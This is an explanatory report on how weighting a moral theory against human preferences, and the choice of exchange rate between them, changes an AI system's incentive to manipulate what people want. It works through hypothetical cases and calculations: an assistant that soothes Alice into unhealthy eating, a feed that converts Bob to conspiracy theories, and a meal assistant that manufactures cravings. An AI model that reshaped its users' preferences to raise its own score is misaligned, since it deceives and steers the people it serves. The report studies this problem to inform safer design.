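# How methods of comparing moral theories change an AI's incentive to manipulate human preferences

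## Objectives that combine a moral theory with human preferences

An AI system that makes choices on people's behalf can use a mixed objective, which scores each option by a moral theory and by people's preferences, then adds the two scores with a weight on each. Because an AI system can help to change people's preferences, it may get a higher score by changing them first and then satisfying them. The strength of this incentive depends on how the designer puts the two scores on one scale, and philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have proposed several ways of doing that.

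Suppose an AI assistant plans and orders a household's meals. Its designer believes that animal suffering is bad whether or not anyone cares about it, so one part of the assistant's objective scores each menu by the animal suffering involved in producing it. This is the realist component, R, named after moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. The other part, the preference component, P, scores each menu by how well it satisfies the people who eat it. P has weight p, a number between 0 and 1, and R has weight 1−p. At p = 0 the assistant chooses menus only by animal suffering, and at p = 1 it chooses them only by the household's satisfaction.

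### Moral uncertainty and the case for mixing

The vocabulary for such mixtures comes from work on human decisions. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe a woman with £20 who could buy herself a restaurant meal or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but is unsure whether she has to give the money away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. This uncertainty about morality is called moral uncertainty. Her credence in a moral theory is her degree of belief in it, written as a number between zero and one. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a theory, and a choiceworthiness function expresses this strength as a number, with higher numbers for stronger reasons.

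The preference component fits this scheme if we treat it as a separate theory, under which an option is choiceworthy to the degree that it gives people what they want. The weight p is then the credence in that theory. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the agent must compromise between several choiceworthiness functions instead of maximizing a single reward function, as an ordinary learning agent does. The designer sets the credences, based on either personal belief or a survey of the people concerned.

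Fixed weights may also be the realistic case because an AI may have no way to learn which moral theory is correct. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, describes an agent whose true objective depends on how a coin landed in a box that an explosion has since destroyed. If the agent can never find out how the coin landed, it will behave from then on as if it were certain of a single objective, half of one utility function plus half of the other. Uncertainty about values makes an agent behave differently from one with a fixed mixture only if some conceivable observation would bear on the question. It is hard to say what the meal assistant could observe that would settle whether suffering is bad independently of all attitudes. If nothing could, the assistant will act on the mixture.

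A designer might want to combine a moral theory with human preferences because each is open to doubt. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) set out the doubts about moral truth. Moral facts that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes may not exist, and if they do, people may have no reliable way to know them. One argument for the second doubt is that natural selection shaped human values without tending to track moral truth, so those values are poor evidence of what is right. Dale and Saad call the standing of such arguments extremely controversial, but an argument can affect how confident a designer should be even if it is unsound. A designer who takes this one seriously will hesitate to rely on R alone.

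Relying only on P is no safer. Some people are sadists, and Dale and Saad suggest, based on humanity's moral record, that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. P is the easier component to build, because social scientists know how to measure preferences and engineers know how to train systems on them, while many moral notions are hard to formalise. But that doesn't make it the right one. Dale and Saad favour a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks over either component alone or a weighted sum of the two. The parliament may act only when its members largely agree.

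### Why changing wants can raise the score

P measures how well what people get matches what they want, so a system can improve the match by changing either one. The meal assistant can learn to order a better curry, or it can get the household to stop minding a bad one.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a similar case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. So it supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. Whether it has served her depends on whether we judge by her original preferences or her later ones.

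To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. In the standard model, an agent takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, and the same function determines the reward at every step. Their dynamic reward version adds the person's state of mind, θ, which can change from step to step, partly because of what the agent does. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can have several rewards, and the designer has to decide which one counts.

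In the central example, a system can, at each step, either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob begins in his natural state, in which he scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at +10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state.

"What Bob wants" now has at least three readings. On the initial reading, Bob as he is at the first step scores everything that happens, which resembles learning a model of someone's preferences once and then optimizing it. On the each-moment reading, Bob scores each step as he is at that step, which is close to how recommender systems that count clicks work. On the final reading, Bob as he is at the end scores the whole run in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training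 chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. Here u_θ(a) is the score that Bob in state θ gives to action a, and his state is θ₀ at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H after H steps. The totals below are this report's own calculations from the scores just given, for a run of three steps.

| Reading | What P adds up over the run | Do nothing throughout | Expose Bob throughout |
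|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | u_θ₀(a_t) | 30 | −300 |
| Preferences at each moment | u_θt(a_t) | 30 | 100 |
| Final preferences | u_θH(a_t) | 30 | 300 |

On the each-moment reading, a system that exposes Bob to the material loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one. Over two steps exposure totals 0, while leaving him alone totals 20. From three steps on, exposure scores higher, which agrees with the published result that the best policy always influences Bob for any horizon longer than two. The manipulation payoff is the P score under manipulation minus the P score under the best alternative. In Bob's case it is 90H − 200 for a run of H steps, which gives 70 points at three steps and 700 at ten. It grows with the length of the run because Bob's initial dislike of the material lowers the score only at the first step, while the reward comes at every later one.

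Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the system can achieve a higher average score per step by changing the person than by not doing so, then over a long enough run every optimal policy changes the person. Shortening the run is only a partial remedy. Clickbait raises the score immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it where a more far-sighted one would not.

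The final reading restrains the system even less. Exposure scores higher after a single step, by 100 to 10, because the sum leaves out the natural Bob's objection. The initial reading protects Bob if he is in his natural state when the system first encounters him, but if he has already been converted, the system will work to keep him that way, even when he drifts back and wants to be left alone. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each makes the system either too ready to influence people or too cautious to be of much use.

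One can defend the each-moment reading by accepting that, if the scores are right, Bob gains more as a conspiracy theorist than he loses by becoming one, so the system should convert him. But this defense assumes that good and bad moments add up over a life, and that a point for the natural Bob is worth the same as a point for the converted Bob. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Letting the natural Bob object more strongly as the run gets longer, say with a score of −1,000 instead of −100, doesn't help, because the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep escalating without limit.

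### Three routes to a higher score

Converting Bob raises P because the converted Bob cares ten times as much about getting his conspiracy theories as the natural Bob cares about being left alone. Making people want something more strongly is one way to raise P. The meal assistant could talk up Friday's curry all week until the household craves it, and then serve the curry it was going to serve anyway. This works whenever satisfying a strong desire adds more to P than satisfying a weak one, as it does on most theories of preference satisfaction. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an extreme case, a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a fierce daily desire for more of itself. If someone is made addicted and given a lifetime's supply, a simple tally of their satisfied desires comes out far higher than before, though hardly anyone would call their life better. A common response is to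 count people's preferences about their lives as a whole, since a person can prefer a life that contains fewer satisfied desires. Giving someone the drug then no longer raises P, unless the system also manipulates their whole-life preferences.

Alice's assistant instead made her want what was easy to provide. Similarly, a meal assistant on a tight budget might persuade the family that frozen pizza is as good as anything. The assistant benefits even if nobody's desire for dinner grows, because the same desire now costs less to satisfy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that would make a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but increase their lifetime well-being, and possibly even the satisfaction of their desires. The essay holds that taking the pill could be worse for someone who would rather honour their existing attachments.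 A preference component that only adds up satisfaction does not account for this possibility.

The remaining route, which exists only because the objective is mixed, is to make people want what the moral theory already recommends. Suppose the household likes steak. Steak scores poorly on R and lentils score poorly on P, so the assistant loses something whichever it orders. If the household comes to want lentils, a lentil dinner scores well on both, and the conflict between the components disappears without any change in the theory. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a similar commercial and political problem, which it calls preference laundering. Over a long interaction, a system's own objectives become encoded in its user's preferences, while it seems only to be serving them. In the mixed objective, the moral theory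 takes the place of the commercial interest. R may not discourage the manipulation either. The manipulation would itself be wrong under a theory that values autonomy, but under one that counts only animal suffering, it doesn't matter how the household came to like lentils.

### Manipulation and legitimate persuasion

Good influence often changes what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point to schools that try to form a sense of fairness in children and to public health campaigns against smoking. Manipulation therefore needs a narrower definition than "changing preferences". Here, preference manipulation means changing what people want because the new wants score better, and not because the change is good for them or they endorse it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or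 decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. The two definitions usually cover the same conduct, but an assistant that openly announced a plan to make the household crave curry, because cravings score well, would be manipulating only under the first.

The formal model often represents manipulation and legitimate persuasion in the same way. Carroll and colleagues show this with an AI personal trainer. Diana, tired and scrolling on the couch, doesn't want a nudge to exercise and scores one at −100. Once a nudge has got her moving, she is glad of it and scores further nudges at +100 each. The states, actions, scores and transitions are exactly the same as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy feed, but any rule that uses only the mathematical model has to treat the two alike. Designers could try to add whatever distinguishes the two cases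 to the model. Carroll and colleagues grant that their result depends partly on what the model omits, but they doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant information in practice, and they think it quite plausible that a system would learn much the same scores in both settings.

Asking people afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because the converted Bob endorses his conversion just as the energized Diana endorses her workout. Kanwal and Tran conclude that an AI system judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences might be respecting people's agency or reshaping their wants to get their compliance, and that the satisfaction score alone isn't enough to tell which. For the meal assistant, this means the weight on P rewards a good argument for lentils and a campaign of guilt and flattery equally, if both leave the household wanting lentils to the same degree.

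### The missing common scale

So far the mixed objective has been a weighted sum of R and P, but the two are not in the same units. The meal assistant's R measures animal suffering, and its P measures how much people enjoyed their dinner. Writing both as numbers does not make them comparable, because a theory's numbers are partly arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues explain that many theories give choiceworthiness only on an interval scale. Such a scale fixes the ratios between differences, so one can say that the step from A to B is twice the step from B to C, but it does not fix the zero point or the size of the unit. If x represents a theory correctly, so does ax + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature correctly.

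Within a single theory, the choice of a and b doesn't affect which option ranks highest. In a sum of two theories, b still has no effect, since it changes every option's total by the same amount, but a can change which option ranks highest. Suppose lentils score 10 on R and 2 on P, steak scores 0 on R and 9 on P, and preferences get a tenth of the weight. Lentils then total 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and steak totals 0.9. If the household starts rating its dinners out of 1,000 instead of 10, but likes each dish exactly as much as before, lentils total 29 and steak totals 90, so the assistant orders steak.

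Adding the raw numbers therefore already sets an exchange rate of one to one. To choose the rate deliberately, a designer needs a further quantity, k, the number of units of P that count as equal to one unit of R. The objective then becomes (1−p)·k·R + p·P. Neither the moral theory nor the household's preferences determines k. Dale and Saad raise the question of how to compare value across theories as an open challenge for any method that weighs theories by their credences. The same question applies to the gains from manipulation. Until someone sets k, there is no fact about whether the 70 points that a system gains by converting Bob outweigh a grave wrong on the realist side or count for almost nothing against a trivial one.

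## How the choice of scale decides whether manipulation pays

Once k has a value, we can work out whether a mixed objective rewards manipulation with a few lines of algebra. A designer can reverse the answer by changing only k, without changing people's preferences, the moral theory or the weight p. Philosophers have studied common scales for moral theories, and AI researchers have separately studied systems that change the preferences they serve. This report derives the connection between the two.

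### The threshold credence

With both components on a common scale, the mixed objective is what *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls expected choiceworthiness, and the most widely suggested method for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximize it. For an option X it is

Score(X) = p·P(X) + (1−p)·k·R(X)

Let M be the manipulative option and A any alternative to it. Switching from A to M brings a gain of P(M) − P(A) on the preference component and a loss of R(A) − R(M) on the realist component. M scores higher than A when

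p·gain > (1−p)·k·loss

If the gain and the loss are both positive, collecting the terms in p gives p·(k·loss + gain) > k·loss. M therefore wins whenever p is above the threshold credence

p* = k·loss / (k·loss + gain)

A higher p* means a weaker incentive, because P needs more weight before manipulation is worthwhile. M has to beat every alternative, so P's weight must exceed the highest threshold, which comes from the alternative with the highest ratio of loss to gain. Changing k cannot change which alternative that is, because k multiplies every loss by the same factor.

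The same inequality can be written as p/(1−p) > k·loss/gain. The left side is the odds on P, which are 1 when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.9. Multiplying k by five has the same effect as dividing the odds by five, so an objective with p = 0.5 and k = 5 leads to the same choices as one with p = 1/6 and k = 1.

### A menu with four options

Suppose the meal assistant has four options. It can do nothing and leave the household to its usual shopping (N). It can order a creamy vegetable curry, which is what the household wants now (S). It can follow the moral theory and order a lentil stew, which involves the least animal suffering (T). Or it can spend weeks getting the household to crave cheap fried chicken, and then order that (M). P uses the household's final preferences, so the household scores the chicken after it has come to crave it. It gives the chicken 100, ten times the score it now gives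 the curry. The figures are invented, and the calculations are this report's own.

| Option | P | R | Score at p = 0.5, k = 1 | Score at p = 0.5, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S: serve present wants | 10 | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| T: follow the moral theory | 6 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| M: manipulate, then satisfy | 100 | −10 | 45 | 25 |

Against N, manipulation gains 100 on P and loses 10 on R. Against S it gains 90 and loses 18, and against T it gains 94 and loses 20. The ratios of loss to gain are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.21, so T is the hardest to beat, and

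p* = 20k / (20k + 94)

At k = 1 the threshold is 0.175, so the assistant manipulates the household even if its designer gives P a weight of only 0.2. At k = 5 the threshold is 0.515, so an assistant with p = 0.5 orders the lentils. The threshold keeps rising with k, to 0.81 at k = 20 and 0.955 at k = 100, but never reaches 1.

The result at k = 1 resembles a known weakness of expected choiceworthiness. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) objects that theories that assign very high stakes to most situations can dominate the decision. The stakes usually come from the theory, but here the assistant creates them, because P has 100 points at stake only if the assistant first produces the craving.

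When only N, S and T are available, the assistant prefers the curry to the lentils if the odds on P exceed k/2, which at p = 0.5 means any k below 2. All four methods in this report choose S from these three options at p = 0.5, assuming that k = 1 where a method doesn't set the rate and that N is the outcome if bargaining fails. The methods disagree only when manipulation is possible.

### What a change of scale cannot do

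Suppose the designer replaces P with aP + b, where a is positive. The constant b doesn't affect the choice, and the gain from manipulation is multiplied by a. If that gain was positive, it stays positive however small a is, so M still scores higher than the alternative under P. In the combined score, multiplying P by a has the same effect as dividing k by a. Rescaling can therefore change how much the incentive within P counts against R, but it can't reverse that incentive.

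This holds only if the same a applies to all of P. When P draws on the preferences of several possible future selves, rescaling each self's scores separately can reverse the direction. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) comes close to this point. It studies an agent that learns which reward function to pursue while already acting on what it has learned, and it calls the learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift the expected result.

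In one example, a child can ask either parent which career to value, and will adopt the answer. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child loses a point for asking the mother, whichever career it ends up valuing. It asks her anyway, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

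If we divide the whole banker reward function by 10, including the penalty, asking the mother yields 0.9 by this report's arithmetic, so the child asks the father instead. Armstrong and colleagues prove more generally that a learning process is riggable exactly when some affine relabelling of its reward functions (a transformation that preserves weighted averages of them) would lead the agent to do worse than it could have done, with certainty and on every reward function in play. Their theorem concerns learning, whereas the objective here has fixed weights, but in both settings the relative scale of the rewards can determine which values a system tries to bring about.

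Human decisions can have the same structure. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers someone who values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but who would value parenthood at 128 after adopting a child. He gives the present self three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, so parenthood scores 38 and remaining child-free scores 12. Any weight above 1/30 on the future self would favour adoption. If the same future enthusiasm were scored 12.8 instead of 128, the future self would need more than 5/6 of the weight. Whether both numbers could describe the same enthusiasm depends on how one compares the strength of desires across selves. Rescaling all of P together does not change that comparison.

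### When the moral theory opposes the manipulation

In the four-option example, R opposes M, so for any p below 1, a high enough exchange rate k prevents the manipulation. The rate must exceed the odds on P multiplied by gain/loss, or 4.7 times the odds in this example. The designer needs a k above 4.7 at p = 0.5, above 42.3 at p = 0.9, and above 465 at p = 0.99.

A rate that is high enough to deter one manipulation may be too low to deter a more rewarding one. When a system judges Bob's exposure to conspiracy theories by his preferences at each moment, it gains 70 points over three steps and 700 over ten. Suppose R counts converting Bob as a single wrong, with a loss of 20, and p is 0.5. Then k has to exceed 3.5 for the three-step run and 35 for the ten-step run. No fixed k is enough for runs of every length. If R instead counts a loss of 20 at every step, the loss grows with the gain, and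 a k of 4.5 is enough for a run of any length.

Raising k also has a drawback in ordinary decisions. The assistant prefers curry to lentils only if the odds on P exceed k/2, and it refrains from manipulation only if they are below k/4.7. No odds satisfy both conditions, so when M is available, no combination of p and k makes the assistant serve the curry. If k is low enough for the household's present tastes to decide dinner, the assistant manipulates those tastes. Raising k enough to prevent this makes it order lentils, even on days when no manipulation is possible, if the same k applies then.

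Changing what R measures can do better than changing its scale. Suppose R counts the manipulation itself as a grave wrong and gives M a score of −100 instead of −10. At k = 1, the assistant then serves the curry for any p between about 0.33 and 0.55. At p = 0.5, the curry scores 9, the lentils 8 and the manipulation 0. The larger penalty applies only to M, so it doesn't affect the choice between curry and lentils. Raising k does affect that choice, because it increases the weight of every moral difference, including the small one between the two dinners.

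One possible reason for a moral theory to include such a penalty comes from Pettigrew. He objects to governments, and perhaps other actors with great power over someone's life, steering people toward ends they have not settled on and would not have set for themselves. He thinks this can be wrong even if people later endorse their new ends. Under an R that includes this objection, the household's new craving counts against the assistant, even if the household is grateful for it.

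### When the moral theory is indifferent

If the assistant runs its campaign for the curry instead of the fried chicken, R's score for the curry is still 8, because R counts only animal suffering. P's score rises from 10 to 100. The loss under R relative to S is zero, so p* is zero however large k is. The assistant therefore prefers the campaign to the plain curry at every p above zero.

Under R, the lentils still score two points more than the curry. So the assistant orders lentils if p is below 0.021 at k = 1, or below 0.096 at k = 5. A higher k widens the range of p in which it chooses lentils. Raising k never makes the assistant serve the curry without first creating a craving for it.

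If R is indifferent between all the options on the menu, even that limited protection disappears. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats a wholly indifferent theory as a special case and leaves its scores unchanged, because rescaling them would mean dividing by zero and their scale makes no difference to the choice. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* avoids dividing by zero by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, and an indifferent theory also has no effect on the outcome there.

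This is sensible for choosing between two equally harmless desserts, since only the household's tastes bear on that choice, but much less sensible for deciding whether to change those tastes. Since R is indifferent, P alone determines the choice, even if the designer gave P only one thousandth of the weight. To stop the manipulation, the designer has to change R so that it is no longer indifferent or change which preferences P counts.

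### When both components favour it

The assistant could also get the household to crave lentils. Suppose the new taste lasts, so the family eats less meat at restaurants too. This option then scores 12 on R, two more than ordering lentils without the campaign, and 100 on P, which makes it the highest-scoring option on both components. The formula for p* no longer applies, because there is no loss to set against the gain. The assistant chooses the campaign at every p from 0 to 1 and at every positive k.

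This is hard to avoid under the weak Pareto principle, a standard requirement for combining theories. As *Accounting for Context* (2026) defines it for moral uncertainty, the principle requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking does too. A weighted sum with fixed positive weights always satisfies the principle, because positive differences cannot add up to a negative one. *Accounting for Context* shows that some methods violate it if they also adjust the credences to the context in a way that can produce any pattern of credences. The child who asks its mother for career advice also violates it by choosing an action that is worse on both reward functions.

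Violations of weak Pareto usually count as defects. Here, though, any method that satisfies the principle ranks the lentil campaign above every honest alternative. That is not a strong reason to give up weak Pareto, because R and P each already rank the campaign above those alternatives. If that ranking is wrong, at least one of them leaves out something that matters.

Correcting P alone may not reverse the choice. If P used the household's initial preferences, and the household cared only about what it ate, the lentils would score 6 on P with or without the campaign, and the campaign would still score two points higher on R. To reverse the choice, R would have to count the manipulation as bad in itself, or P would have to include the household's wish not to be manipulated.

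### Normalization as a choice of k

A normalization method tries to derive the exchange rate between theories from their scores. Part of its appeal is that the theories don't need to share any values. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes one theory on which only happiness matters and another on which only virtue does. One can still measure how widely each theory's scores are spread and rescale the scores so that the two spreads are equal.

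Let s_P and s_R be the chosen measures of spread for P and R. They could be ranges, for instance, or standard deviations. The normalized score is p·P/s_P + (1−p)·R/s_R. Multiplying it by s_P leaves the ranking of the options unchanged and gives p·P + (1−p)·(s_P/s_R)·R. This is the original objective, with

k = s_P / s_R

Any method of this kind amounts to a choice of k. The formula also shows how manipulation can reduce the incentive to manipulate. In the example, M raises the top P score from 10 to 100. If the method includes M when it measures the spread, this increases s_P, which raises k and p*. But M also lowers the bottom R score from 0 to −10, which increases s_R and lowers k. The methods differ in how strongly they respond to each change.

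Bargaining methods fit the same formula less directly. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls a normalization individual if it rescales each theory independently of the other theories and the credences, and collective if the rescaling may depend on them. It classes the Nash bargaining solution, among others, as collective. It also notes that, apart from ties, an outcome maximizes some weighted sum of the theories' scores if no alternative is better by one theory without being worse by another. This holds in general only if the agent can randomize between options. When it holds, we can describe the bargain by a value of k, though the bargaining determines that value together with the outcome.

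A designer who uses a statistical measure also has to decide which options it covers. Narrow normalization rescales the theories within the present menu, so the assistant calculates s_P and s_R again for each decision. Broad normalization rescales them once, over all the decisions the agent might face. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* prefers a broad version in which each theory's spread is its expected range or variance across all those menus. The probabilities used in that expectation come from the agent's fundamental prior, its degrees of belief before it has any evidence, so the scale stays the same as the agent learns more.

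*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* uses something close to a broad scale for an agent that makes a series of choices. It averages the variance of each theory's scores over the states that the agent encounters. But the agent's policy influences which states it encounters, so the scale still depends partly on its behaviour.

The choice between narrow and broad normalization can change what the meal assistant does. With p = 0.5 and a menu of N, S and T, k is 1 and the assistant orders curry. If M, the fried-chicken campaign, is added to the menu, narrow range normalization raises k to 5, and the assistant switches to lentils even though it doesn't choose the new option. If a broad method had fixed k at 1 beforehand, the assistant would begin the campaign.

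## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

So far the meal assistant has maximized expected choiceworthiness by picking the option with the highest weighted sum. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule as the default when the theories can be compared on a common scale, and turn to other rules when they can't. The rule uses every score at its full size, so the incentive to manipulate grows with every point that manipulation adds.

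### The case for the rule

A simpler rule is to act on the theory that seems most likely to be true. MacAskill and colleagues object that the result then depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which favours killing one person to save ten, and 40% in a view that forbids it, so under this rule she should kill. She then realizes that what she called utilitarianism is two slightly different theories, and that she has 30% credence in each. Both still favour killing, but the view that forbids it now has the highest credence, so she should refrain.

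The meal assistant could have the same problem. If R has a weight of 0.6 and the designer splits it into two theories with 0.3 each, P now has the largest weight, at 0.4. The assistant would start to manipulate, even if both versions of R scored the menu identically. In that case, the split would not change a weighted sum.

A weighted sum can also select a compromise. In another of the book's cases, Susan is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Her first option is permissible if it doesn't and extremely wrong if it does. Her second is extremely wrong if it doesn't and permissible if it does. Her third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, but a rule that always follows a single theory could never select it. On the meal assistant's menu, the curry is the compromise because it comes second on both components, although the weighted sum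 never picks it while the chicken is available.

The main argument for the rule is an analogy with uncertainty about ordinary facts, for which maximizing expected value is the standard method. Suppose Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken. MacAskill and colleagues find that bizarre and conclude that one rule should cover both.

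It can make sense to assign probabilities to moral truths even if they could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

These arguments concern how to combine the scores, not whether the scores measure the right things. Someone can accept every argument and still deny that a craving the assistant created is worth 100 points.

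### A rule without an exchange rate

An assistant might switch from lentils to steak because a household started rating its dinners out of 1,000, even though nobody's tastes had changed. Makins (2025) points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that nothing within moral theories can settle how to calibrate their scales. He argues that a recommendation that changes with an arbitrary choice does not count as a recommendation.

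*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* reports the same effect in trained agents. The experiments use four small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to harm one person to save several. A trolley moves one square at a time toward X people on the track. The agent can move to a switch, and if it is standing there when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns and hits a bystander instead. Other versions let the agent push a large man onto the track, lie to a guard who protects him, or trigger a "doomsday" that harms many people.

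In training, X varies between 1 and 10. The credences also vary, and the agent receives them as an input, so the researchers can test one trained agent under many combinations of credences. They map its choices across 300 settings of the credences and 300 values of X.

The rescaling test uses the simplest world, with a utilitarian theory and a deontological one, which judges acts by rules. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so using the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so using the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. A "boosted" version changes the deontological −1 to −10, which leaves that theory's preferences unchanged. The map of the agent's choices still changes markedly, whereas an agent that normalizes by variance makes the same choices on both scales.

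By this report's calculation from the scores, an agent with equal credence in the theories should use the switch when X, the number of people on the track, is above 2 on the original scale, but only when X is above 11 on the boosted one. Since X never exceeds 10, the agent with boosted scores should always let the trolley run. With ten people on the track, an agent should use the switch if its credence in the utilitarian theory is above 0.10 on the original scale or 0.53 on the boosted one. The experiment used one training run per variant and handwritten scores, so it provides little evidence about larger systems, but it does confirm that training doesn't remove the effect of an arbitrary unit.

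### Payoffs and prohibitions at full size

Once the designer fixes k, the threshold p* depends on how much P gains from the manipulation and how much R loses. The table varies the two scores for the fried-chicken campaign, M, and leaves the rest of the menu unchanged. The thresholds are this report's own calculations at k = 1.

| P's score for M | R's score for M | Threshold p* | Alternative that is hardest to beat |
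|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | 0.175 | Lentils (T) |
| 1,000 | −10 | 0.020 | Lentils (T) |
| 100 | −1,000 | 0.918 | Curry (S) |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | 0.505 | Curry (S) |

If the assistant can make the craving ten times as strong, it will manipulate even if the designer gives P a weight of only 0.03. A severe prohibition in R protects the household up to a P weight of 0.918, but a stronger craving can cancel much of that protection, as the last row shows. When the gain is much larger than the loss, p* is roughly k·loss/gain, so each tenfold increase in the gain divides the threshold by about ten.

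Any positive weight on P, however small, can favor manipulation if the payoff is large enough. Suppose Bob's conversion again counts as a single loss of 20 under R, and his preferences at each moment are used under P. Then even at p = 0.01 and k = 1, manipulation has the higher expected choiceworthiness once the run reaches 25 steps.

How much a real system would gain from manipulating preferences depends partly on how far it can change what people want, which is harder to measure than how far it can change what they do. The assistant might get the household to buy fried chicken by listing it first, which changes only the household's behaviour. It might persuade the household that chicken is healthier, which changes a belief but not the desire for good health. Or it might make the household crave chicken, which changes a preference. Sales figures would look the same in all three cases, so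 a large effect on purchases is weak evidence of a large effect on preferences. But a designer who builds P from purchases gives the assistant an incentive to use all three kinds of influence, because each raises the score.

### Fanaticism

The problem of fanaticism is that a theory with high stakes can decide the outcome even if its credence is tiny. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, under which the lie scores +9.99, and 1% in an absolutist theory under which no consequences can justify lying. If we represent this as a score of minus infinity, Doug must not lie, even if his credence in absolutism falls to one in a billion.

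Finite scores can have a similar effect, which Makins calls swamping. MacAskill and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which someone is unsure whether to maximize total happiness or average happiness. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, the rule favours the policy unless the person is more than 99.9999999916% confident that the average is what matters.

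In the mixed objective, a designer might want R to be fanatical. If R scored manipulation at minus infinity, p* would be 1, so the assistant would refuse to manipulate at every p below 1. But almost any dinner has some small chance of changing the household's tastes. If the rule also takes expected values over what might happen, and R counts an accidental change of taste as manipulation, every option scores minus infinity and the assistant cannot choose between them.

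MacAskill and colleagues describe a further breakdown for human decision-makers. They think a person should give some credence to theories on which a given option is infinitely wrong and some to theories on which it is infinitely right, which makes its expected choiceworthiness undefined. A system with only two components avoids this problem as long as its designer doesn't assign them opposing infinities. A large finite penalty for manipulation avoids both breakdowns, but a strong enough craving can outweigh it.

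Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem of fanaticism, suggested that one could accept the result. This response has some merit, because the sensitivity to stakes that causes swamping is also one of the rule's attractions. Makins compares it to wearing a seatbelt, which is worthwhile even though a crash is unlikely, because so much is at stake. If a small chance of a grave wrong should sometimes outweigh a likely but minor benefit, then a smaller chance of a much graver wrong should do so too.

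The result is easier to accept when R has the high stakes than when P does. How bad animal suffering is under R doesn't depend on what the assistant does, whereas the 100 points under P exist only because the assistant created the craving. Accepting the result when P has the high stakes requires believing that satisfying an artificial craving is worth ten times as much as serving a dinner that people already wanted. Anyone who doubts this has a reason to change P, whatever they think about fanaticism.

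Ross also suggested giving fanatical theories zero or infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject this as overconfident, since a person can imagine evidence that would make absolutism more credible. They add that fanaticism also arises under factual uncertainty, where no known solution is wholly satisfactory, and they expect the best solution there to work for moral uncertainty too.

The standard proposal is to bound the scores. If the designer caps P at 20 for any option, then at p = 0.5 and k = 1 the curry scores 9, the lentils 8 and the manipulation 5, so the assistant serves the curry. By this report's arithmetic, any cap below 28 has the same effect. A cap works where no value of k could, because it lowers only the manipulation's score.

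However, a cap on each dinner doesn't limit the total over many dinners. If the craving lasts for years and R counts the campaign as a single wrong, the gains can still add up to more than the loss. A cap on the lifetime total would prevent this, but it would make the value of a decision depend on the past, which is one of the problems MacAskill and colleagues describe. A household that had enjoyed thousands of good dinners would be close to the cap, so its next dinner would hardly count.

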